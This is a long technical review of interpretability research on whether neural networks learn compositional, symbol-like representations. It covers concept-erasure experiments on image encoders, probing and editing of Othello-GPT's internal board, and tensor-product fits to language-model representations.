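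The direct classifier recognised classes only at layers where the probes could recognise the parts. This is weak evidence for compositional representations, because anything that can identify a dax can also identify an oval. For most models, the direct classifier's accuracy was close to that of the three probes combined, but it was often slightly higher, especially in the models without pretraining. In those cases the classifier must have used something the probes missed.

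The researchers then compared the probes' answers with the direct classifier's for each picture. If the probes mistake a dax's ovals for rectangles, the classifier should call the picture a blick. They measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the answers are independent and 1 when one determines the other. Agreement stayed low until the final layer for most models, with CLIP's vision transformer as a possible exception. The probes and the classifier made similar numbers of mistakes, but on different pictures.

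Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive. If a layer doesn't distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probes and the classifier will both answer at random, and their answers will differ even if both rely on the same representation. The high agreement at the final layer is also inconclusive, because two classifiers that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, however each gets its answers. The measure is most useful at layers where accuracy is intermediate, which Lovering and Pavlick did not analyse separately.

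### Composite symbols or weak erasure?

Lovering and Pavlick offer two main explanations for the failure on causality. The models may store each composite as its own symbol, in addition to the symbols for its parts, and use only the composite symbol to choose a name. Or INLP may have failed to erase the parts.

An invented example with four classes shows how composite symbols could produce the observed pattern:

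| Class | Vector |
|---|---|
| Horizontal ovals | (1, 1, 1) |
| Horizontal rectangles | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Vertical ovals | (1, −1, −1) |
| Vertical rectangles | (−1, 1, −1) |

The first number encodes the shape and the third encodes the layout. The second has no meaning by itself, but combined with the first it identifies the class. Erasing the third number makes the average vector for "horizontal" equal to the average for "vertical", so even a newly trained logistic regression probe for layout gets weights of zero. The shape is still readable, so the system passes `is_modular`. But the four classes still have distinct vectors, and a linear `predict` can classify them all correctly. The system therefore fails `is_causal`, even though the erasure was as thorough as a linear method of this kind can make it.

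Whether such a system would satisfy Fodor depends on how the symbols are connected. Lovering and Pavlick ask whether having the composite symbol entails having the symbol for "oval". If it doesn't, the composite resembles the "A&B" node in Fodor and Pylyshyn's second toy machine, a node that has no parts despite its label.

Weak erasure is a simpler explanation, and there are good reasons to suspect it. Lovering and Pavlick describe each round of INLP as removing one direction, but layout has three values. The average vectors for the three layouts normally form a triangle, and removing one direction flattens it onto a line, usually leaving three separate points that a new linear classifier could tell apart. Stroke has only two values, so this problem doesn't apply, but several directions may encode stroke too. INLP may also pick the wrong direction, because removing the direction that best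 predicts a concept doesn't necessarily make the concept hardest to predict from what remains. Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP paper, explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he and his colleagues had tried to prove the method optimal and found that it is not optimal for classification.

The attempted proof led to another method, RLACE, which trains a classifier to predict the concept from the altered vectors while adjusting a projection to make the classifier fail. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated project page that extends Lovering's work at Brown University, compares the two methods on the same 18 classes, using CLIP's vision transformer. After INLP, the probes again failed but the class predictions stayed accurate. After RLACE, accuracy fell for both the probes and the class predictions. If the model had relied only on composite symbols of the kind in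 the example, linear erasure of the parts should have left the class predictions largely intact. The comparison therefore favours weak erasure as the explanation for INLP's result.

This evidence is preliminary, however. The project page gives no accuracies in its text and describes no comparison with random directions. RLACE's success also depended heavily on its settings. It had to remove more than one direction, but removing 15 or more hurt performance, and 10,000 rounds of training often worked better than the default 75,000. Searching for settings that lower accuracy may lead researchers to ones that do general damage, although the page reports that the concepts they didn't target stayed readable.

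RLACE was also unreliable at erasing information in another study. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) tested erasure in BERT with probes trained on separate data. BERT had to choose between verb forms in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and the researchers tried to remove information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They scored completeness from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the separate probe gives "singular" and "plural" equal probability after the erasure. In BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 and RLACE 0.30. At 0.33, the probe still gave one of the two answers, though not necessarily the correct one, a probability of about 83% on average.

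A third linear method, AlterRep, did much better. It uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the vector to the other side of the boundary instead of removing grammatical number, so that a singular subject becomes plural. Its completeness was 1.00, and in most settings BERT then chose the wrong verb form nearly every time. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does worse because it may produce vectors that correspond to no possible input. A sentence with "boys" in place of "boy" exists, but no English sentence has a subject without number. Classifiers that weren't trained on such vectors can give arbitrary answers.

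The same objection applies to the pictures, because every arrangement of shapes has a layout. A better version of `is_causal` might replace "oval" with "rectangle" in the vector for a dax and check whether the name changes to "blick". Lovering and Pavlick's definition of the test allows this, since it covers changing a constituent as well as removing it. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms* describes an experiment of this kind that adjusted the vectors step by step until a probe detected the new concept. The adjustments could change the model's answers to the intended class, most easily for layout and least easily for stroke. But such a search can find any change that works, including one that never occurs when the model processes a real picture. Canby and colleagues found that similar methods considerably damaged other information in BERT's final layer, though they were the most reliable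 option in its first nine layers.

Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the failed test reflects a fundamental problem with neural networks or a limitation of the tools. Later work gives more support to the second explanation, which makes it hard to treat the failure as a finding about the networks, but it does not establish that the models would pass a fair test.

### What conjunction leaves out

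Lovering and Pavlick describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's criteria. They used artificial pictures to ensure that the concepts had the structure the theory requires. They do not claim that the networks resemble people. They looked mainly at each encoder's final output, so they could easily have missed structure in its earlier layers.

The most serious limit is that the concepts combine only as a list of properties whose order doesn't matter. A dax is oval, horizontal and clean, and listing these properties in a different order describes the same picture. Order does matter in Pavlick's example from the lecture, where a cat on a mat is different from a mat on a cat. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures each have one shape, one layout and one stroke, so the system never has to record which of two similar things fills which role.

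A very simple scheme would therefore pass all four tests. It gives each of the eight properties its own vector, at right angles to the others, and represents a picture as the sum of the vectors for its three properties. A linear probe can read each property in any combination, removing one property leaves the others unchanged, and a classifier that adds up evidence for the three properties loses only the evidence for the one removed. But a sum of word vectors is the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so distinguishing them requires representations that encode argument order.

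## Li et al.: a board state inside a sequence model

A board game requires a network to record what is where, unlike Lovering and Pavlick's pictures. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. No token in these lists specifies a disc or a colour. They then searched the model's internal vectors for a representation of the board.

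### The task

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose D4 and E4 are white, F4 is black and C4 is empty. Black can play C4, which turns D4 and E4 black. If F4 were white and G4 empty, this line would no longer make the move legal. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the legality of C4 may depend on much earlier moves.

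Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its vectors have 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The weights started out random, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to D4. Li and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next move.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They checked how often each network's most probable next move was illegal in games it had not seen. The error rate was 0.01% after training on random games, 5.17% after training on tournament games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

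To test for memorisation, Li et al. removed every game that opens with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, from the random training games. This excluded about a quarter of the game tree. They trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out a network that has merely stored whole games, but it doesn't show that the network computes a board. As Li et al. point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the training games may have included some of the test boards. A large collection of rules about small groups of squares would also carry over to the missing opening.

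### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the vector at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent after each of the eight layers.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, tournament games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, tournament games | Nonlinear, random games |
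|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

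The nonlinear probe did best on layer 7 of the network trained on random games, where its error rate was 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. Hewitt and Liang warned that a flexible probe can compute some of the answer itself, but the untrained network is a good check on this. The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network's vectors, so it could not have worked out the board from a scrambled record of the moves.

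The linear probes barely improved with training. Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Changing the board in mid-run

Probes can't show whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the vectors while the network ran:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game up to a chosen layer, and use the probe to read the board B from the vector x at the latest move.
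2. Choose one square and a new state for it, for example black instead of white. The target board B′ matches B everywhere else.
3. Change x in small steps, x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, so that the probe reads B′. Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L is its loss when the correct answer is B′, and α sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed.
4. Run the next layer and edit its output in the same way, and so on up to the last layer.
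5. Take the N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and compare them with those legal moves.

The fourth step is necessary because the vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the old board, and attention brings it back. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of C4 after layer 5, and layer 6 restored the original. The network stopped restoring it after they made further edits in later layers.

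Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, worked best. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, while editing only the last few layers leaves too little computation to change the predicted moves.

They tried 1,000 edits that led to boards a legal game can reach and 1,000 that led to unreachable boards. For each edit, they took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the target board, and counted an error for every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Without the edits, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edits, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one. At least 94% of the edits to reachable boards and at least 97% of those to unreachable boards therefore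 produced exactly the right set of moves.

This is much stronger evidence than a change in a model's output after an erasure. The edit gives the square another possible state instead of removing its state, so it avoids the problem with erasure that Canby and colleagues describe. The new output also has to match a specific set of moves determined by the rules, which damage to the vector would be unlikely to produce.

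The unreachable boards matter most for compositionality. They never occurred in training, so the network can't have learned the legal moves for any of them as a unit. It must respond to a new combination of the changed square and the unchanged ones. Li and colleagues describe these boards as far from anything in the training data, which may overstate the difficulty. Each differs in only one square from the board the network had computed, so most of its lines would still be familiar.

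A gradient search could also find a vector that the network never produces by itself. (Interchange interventions reduce this risk by copying a vector from another run instead of searching for one.)

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues used the same edits to explain single moves. If p₀ is the probability of a move before any edit and pₛ is its probability after an edit to square s, the score of the square is

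Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ

They calculated this for every square and coloured the board accordingly to produce a latent saliency map. The method works like occlusion, but it perturbs the internal board instead of the input. Deleting a move from the transcript could make later moves illegal and change many squares at once, whereas an edit to the internal board can change just one square.

For the network trained on random games, the high scores fell almost entirely on the squares that made a move legal. The maps for the tournament network also highlighted many other squares. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to strategy, since predicting an expert's move can depend on more of the board than determining whether the move is legal.

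Like occlusion, the maps change one input at a time, so they can understate an input's importance. In the example where black can play C4, turning D4 black makes the move illegal, because no white disc is left next to C4 on that line. Turning E4 black leaves the move legal, because D4 is still trapped between C4 and E4. The map therefore gives D4 a high score and E4 a low one, although the move would flip both. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking either line leaves it legal, so neither line gets a high score. Editing squares in pairs would reveal this, just as interaction scores reveal combinations of words, but Li and colleagues left the problem to future research.

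### Black and white, or mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network trained on random games, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. With "black", "white" and "empty", a linear probe reached only 75%, and a nonlinear probe reached 98.7%.

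Both sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, but the conversion isn't linear. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is +1 and white to move is −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. Linear erasure failed on this same arrangement earlier, and only a nonlinear probe can learn it.

The size of the original error fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates of 20.4% to 24.3% on the trained networks.

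Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a vector:

x ← x + α · d

where d is the probe's direction for the new state of the chosen square. They did this at every layer, with no gradient search. The average number of errors after flipping a disc was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 without an edit. The simpler edit is also better evidence about how the network stores the board, because a single fixed direction leaves much less room for finding a change that happens to work.

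They found other signs that the network tracks which player owns each disc. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. Another linear probe could identify the discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting its direction changed the predicted moves, though less reliably (0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit).

Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. The measurements are compatible, but the claim that the model's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way" turned out to be wrong. Researchers who probe language models for a category such as "subject" risk the same mistake, since a probe can fail merely because the model divides sentences up differently than they do.

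### Repeating the experiment

Two student or follow-up projects stayed close to the original. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilds the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to describe a vector as a combination of a few features. Some features corresponded to a disc's colour and others to its stability, a strategic property the original probes had not covered.

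Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the result depends on one small network by training seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned highly similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in matching these features without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work provided. The evidence is broader, since it now covers several designs. But the editing experiments are still more informative about whether a network uses its board features to choose a move, because two networks can have similar features without either using them that way.

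### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of the network than the full board did, and this became more common towards the end. They compared the first layer at which their probe had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's final scoring step, applied early, would have given the right moves. The effect remained when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. This complicates the simple account suggested by the editing results, in which the network first works out the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

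Late in the game most squares are full, so a rule such as "this square is empty and surrounded by enemy discs" may often be enough to identify a legal move. Yet after move 30, editing the network's internal board state still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, some of which don't need the whole board.

A 2024 analysis of individual neurons described the network as a bag of heuristics. One neuron responded when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. It then pushed the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's squares. This rule applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs its own rule. The rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct it. The analysis could not rule out that the network also has a general algorithm.

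Many local rules are compatible with a single board, though, because the rules could all contribute to the same representations of the 64 squares, which later layers could then use. The heuristics do undermine the idea that the network has learned the rule of Othello in the general form a person would state.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied the question through the network's outputs. They treated Othello as a finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states (the boards) and fixed rules for moving between them. A network that has recovered the automaton should allow the same continuations after any two games that reach the same board, and different ones when the boards differ.

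Checking only whether a model's next move is legal can miss serious failures. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and a move is legal if the column has room. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

Their tests therefore use longer continuations. For two games that reach the same board, they let the network generate 30 continuations of the first game and checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% in the second. A single exception meant that the pair failed. For different boards, precision is the share of the distinctions the network made that were correct, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it made. They applied the tests to Li and colleagues' own networks:

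| Network | Same board | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games passed almost perfectly. This is good evidence, from behaviour alone, that whatever rules it uses add up to a coherent board. The tournament network failed badly, but the test doesn't suit it very well. It learned to predict what experts play, so it may correctly give a poor but legal move a probability below 1%, and the moves that led to a board may help predict what those players will do next.

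Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. With no moves replaced, both networks played legally to the end. When they replaced a random 1% of moves, the tournament network completed only 66% of its games without an illegal move. When they replaced 10%, it completed 5%, while the other network completed 97%. The tournament network's legal play when it chose every move itself was therefore a poor sign that it could track the board.

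*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, briefly trained the network on a small sample, and looked at its predictions for other games. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. Their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect. A transformer of the same design with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71, so learning the game had not helped.

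In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board itself. The predicted board was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They infer that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves. This fits the training task, which rewards a network for distinguishing two boards only if the difference affects some move.

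These networks were newly trained, not the ones Li and colleagues had edited. The paper gives their rate of legal moves as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, so they may have played much less accurately than a network with an error rate of 0.01%. Additional training also changes the weights, and a network could use a board to predict moves without using it for an unrelated task. The 2025 results therefore give reason to doubt that a network will use its board for other tasks, but they don't overturn the evidence that the original Othello-GPT uses one to choose its moves.

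### What kind of structure a board is

An Othello board is a modest example of symbolic structure. It has 64 positions, each of which can take any of the same three values. The model's representation of a square such as D4 stays readable across games and arrangements of the other squares. Researchers can change that representation on its own, and the predicted moves change as the rules require. This meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that structure affect what a system does. Lovering and Pavlick's networks had failed to meet it under INLP.

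It is less clear whether "mine" is a reusable part. Nanda and colleagues' probe learns a separate direction for each value of each square, 192 in all, so it can succeed even if "mine" at D4 has nothing in common with "mine" at E4. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem for a network with separate primitive features for "John-subject" and "John-object". The neuron tied to A4, B4, C4 and D4 also suggests that at least some of the network's knowledge doesn't transfer between squares. In Li and colleagues' plots of the probe weights, the vectors for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, somewhat more clearly than in an untrained network, so the representations of different squares are at least partly related.

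A board also has a fixed size. Every arrangement fits the same 64 squares, so there are at most 3⁶⁴ arrangements. Sentences have no fixed size, because one clause can contain another, each with its own subject and verb, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the fish ran". A network with one position for "subject" and one for "object" would run out of positions or mix up who did what, as the set of features did with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". In recursive composition, the result of combining parts can itself be a part in a larger combination. A board never becomes a square on another board, so success at Othello can't show that a transformer can compose recursively.

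The rules of Othello do involve another kind of repetition, because each board results from applying a move to the previous one. But Othello-GPT can't compute the board one move at a time. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a 60-move game would need 60 layers, and the network has eight. It has to work out the board largely in parallel, which may be why it relies on so many local rules. To handle nested sentences, a network would need a way to attach the same word or phrase to different roles, including roles inside other phrases, without a separate direction for every pairing.

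## Describing representations as fillers in roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a general way to attach words to roles, for designing networks that could handle symbolic structures. Researchers now also fit it to networks not designed that way, to see whether they learned something similar during training.

### Multiplying words by roles

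Take these vectors for two fillers and two roles, and ignore the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

A sum does not depend on order, so adding the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Adding the role vectors as well would not distinguish the sentences, since both contain one subject and one object.

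The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r and arranges the results in a matrix, with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. Written with a semicolon between rows, the two sentences become

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

The matrices differ, and multiplying one by a role vector recovers that role's filler. For "dogs chase cats", multiplying [0 1; 1 0] by the subject vector gives (0, 1), which is "dogs", and multiplying it by the object vector gives (1, 0), which is "cats".

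This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If object were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by subject would give "dogs" plus 0.6 times "cats". Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would recover "dogs" alone, because that vector's dot product is 1 with subject and 0 with object. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

A real network has no reason to store these products in a tidy grid. The version that researchers fit to networks therefore adds a matrix W and a constant vector b:

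h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here h is the network's vector, and W can stretch, rotate and compress the grid to the right length.

For a fixed role, W(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of f, so each role in effect has its own matrix, and a word's contribution to h is that matrix times the word's vector. "Dogs" has the same vector f in both roles, but its contributions as subject and as object can point in unrelated directions. A probe that detects "dogs" as a subject could therefore fail to detect it as an object, even in a network that fits the equation perfectly. A researcher has to undo the role's matrix to recover f, which is the abstract part of the representation.

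In the toy example, each matrix entry corresponds to one pair, such as "dogs as subject", so the example is no better than the set of primitive features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. The equation differs from such a set only if the fillers or the roles have to share entries, in which case a role's effect on one noun constrains its effect on the others.

### Replacing a network's vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test the equation with a method called DISCOVER:

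1. Choose the fillers and roles for each input. For the list "Q M Z", the fillers are the letters, and the roles could be first, second and third.
2. Keep the network's weights fixed, and adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's outputs are as close as possible to the network's own vectors, measured by mean squared error.
3. On new inputs, put the equation's output in place of the network's vector and let the rest of the network run.

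Approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network still produces the entire correct output. It is a more demanding test than a probe because the equation must supply everything the rest of the network needs, not just one property.

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, under the name Tensor Product Decomposition Networks. The equation closely matched networks that had learned to reproduce their input, but the paper concluded that existing ways of training sentence representations might not produce robust structure.

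McCoy and colleagues first trained networks to take a list of up to six letters and copy it, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends, so that "Q M Z V R" becomes "Q R M V Z". All three tasks require information about which letter is where. The researchers then compared five ways of assigning roles, illustrated here with the list "Q M Z C".

| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
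|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | one letter before, two after | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | same as every other letter | 1 |

In ten recurrent networks that reversed lists, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of at least 99.98%. Right-to-left roles were nearly as good, but left-to-right roles did poorly, although they identify each position just as well. The bag of words, a baseline with no structure, also did poorly.

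The other networks were a feed-forward network, a standard transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. In a standard transformer, each vector may need to represent only one letter, so McCoy and colleagues built the bottleneck version, whose second half can access only the vector at the first position. Bidirectional roles worked for every design and task, with averages above 99% for all except bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, which averaged 97.3%. Neighbour roles always did worse, despite having 35 times as many role vectors to adjust, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain a good fit.

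When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, their original order didn't matter, and the bag of words also fit reasonably well. This is expected if training encourages networks to record order only when the task requires it. But the fit was looser on this task, and even the best role scheme reached only 87.1% for the standard transformer.

### Whole sentences in one vector

A language model computes a vector for every token, so no single vector is the obvious representation of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the period at the end, the first token that can receive information about the whole sentence. They studied seven models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b.

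First they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the text from the period's vector. It perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically more than 85% accurate on lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50% accurate on sentences with varied syntax, where a single wrong word counted as a failure. Then they gave this transformer the equation's output in place of the period's vector.

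Accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences, which have the roles subject, verb and object. The 80 nouns and 16 verbs make 102,400 possible sentences. The equation describes the vectors of all these sentences using 80 contributions for subjects, 80 for objects and 16 for verbs. It could not do this for a network that gave each sentence an arbitrary vector.

However, the fit leaves much unexplained. Zhang and McCoy's *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". R², the share of variation that the fit captures, was over 0.90 for models built to represent whole sentences, but only over 0.60 for three language models' representations of the period. Because only three words vary in these sentences, whatever the equation misses must come from an imperfect fit or from interactions between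 the words, such as something specific to actors seeing chefs.

In recurrent networks that copied or reversed digits, Zhang and McCoy found an average R² of 0.94, but the networks still gave the correct answer 99.97% of the time when the equation's output replaced the real vector. Some of the unexplained variation evidently doesn't affect the answer. Their period experiment has no comparable behavioural test, so we can't tell whether the 40% of variation that may be unexplained there affects the model's output.

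For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. Giving each noun the role "comes after the previous word" did much worse and used 301 roles, compared with 12 for the bidirectional scheme.

In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so a good fit can't show whether the model represents grammatical role or position. In the sentences with varied syntax, the subject can appear in different positions, and there positions fitted clearly better than grammatical roles. This remained true when McCoy and colleagues trained the small transformer to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. The period's vector seems to record mainly the position of each word rather than who did what to whom.

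The small transformer was also more accurate with the equation's output than with the real vectors (96% compared with 71% for GPT-OSS's middle layer). McCoy and colleagues conclude that the period has a symbolic structure that the model realises only approximately, and that the equation provides a cleaner copy. They take this as support for what Smolensky calls limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without exactly implementing one. This view falls between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of their opponents. But the equation computes its output from the words of the sentence, so it can restore details that were faint or missing in the model's vector. The improvement therefore shows that the small transformer had learned to rely on a structure of this kind, but not that GPT-OSS relies on one.

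### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

To test what GPT-OSS itself relies on, McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks:

- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 · 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning statements into questions

GPT-OSS was right on 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of everything else. The researchers then replaced its vectors at all 25 layers (counting the initial lookup table) for every token that varied between problems and for the formatting that followed.

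The comparison covered five role schemes. Under two of them, each token's vector contains only that token. Under the other three, it also contains every earlier token. One of these three gives all tokens the same role, one uses bidirectional positions, and one uses task-specific roles. A task-specific role combines two positions. Under this scheme, for "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb", and the vector at "poet" contains it in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun".

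This last scheme fitted best on all six tasks, though its lead was small on the three language tasks. Its largest loss of accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. It also had more roles than the bidirectional scheme in five of the six tasks (3,771 against 1,329 for code, for example). For syllogisms it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956) but still did better.

These replacements cover only the question, so GPT-OSS still has to compute the answer in its own layers as it writes, using the replaced vectors as input. The experiment therefore shows that the equation preserves the information GPT-OSS needs, in a form it can use. It doesn't show how GPT-OSS multiplies or which attention heads bind fillers to roles.

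### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the equation describes parts that a network actually uses, changing one part should change the output accordingly. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They subtract the contribution of "clever" in its old role and add its contribution in the new one:

h − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

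GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The researchers have to make the corresponding change at every layer and at every token whose vector should contain "clever".

Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, an average of 90.3% had the intended effect. In the tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. Moving a relative clause can also require one of its verbs to change from singular to plural, and the output included this change. Changing the filler 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 · −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

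Unlike the first transformers, GPT-OSS doesn't add ready-made position vectors to its word vectors. The role information that these edits change must therefore have come from training.

When the researchers replaced one filler with another, editing only the word's own vector worked almost as well, but it worked much less well when they changed a role. So GPT-OSS seems to keep a word's identity mostly at that word, but spreads information about structure across several tokens.

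Another experiment addresses the doubt about grammar and position. Consider two changes in the tense task:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but its grammatical roles differ. If GPT-OSS tracked only position, the edit for the first sentence should also work on the second. Instead, each edit worked every time on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. The separation was less clean with relative clauses, where the wrong edits still succeeded 39% and 61% of the time in one comparison. These results are the study's best evidence that GPT-OSS represents something like grammatical roles, and they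 contrast with what the researchers found at the period.

### Pairs left out of the fit

None of this shows that the representation of "clever as subject adjective" has parts. If GPT-OSS had a separate, unstructured vector for every word-role pair, subtracting one vector and adding another would work just as well.

The equation can fit such a network. For the simple sentences, McCoy and colleagues used filler vectors with 100 entries, enough to give each of the 96 nouns and verbs its own entry, so W can assign an arbitrary vector to every pair, as in the toy example. Zhang and McCoy used the equation to predict the effect of copying vectors from a model's run on one sentence into its run on another. Edits built from the equation had almost the same effects as real copies (a correlation of 0.9998 in OLMo-2-13B). But the filler vectors had 128 entries for 82 words and the role vectors had four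 entries for three roles, so the equation could again assign a separate vector to each pair.

McCoy and colleagues therefore left some word-role pairs out when they fitted the equation. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in many sentences but never as the subject. If the model combines words and roles systematically, the equation should still predict the vector for "scientist" as subject, based on "scientist" in other roles and other words as subjects. If the model instead stores each pair as a unit, those other pairs provide no information about the missing one.

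| How the network encodes a sentence | Distinguishes word order | Equation fits familiar pairs | Equation fits withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary vector for each sentence | yes | no | no |
| A sum of word vectors | no | yes | yes |
| A sum of arbitrary vectors, one for each pair | yes | yes | no |
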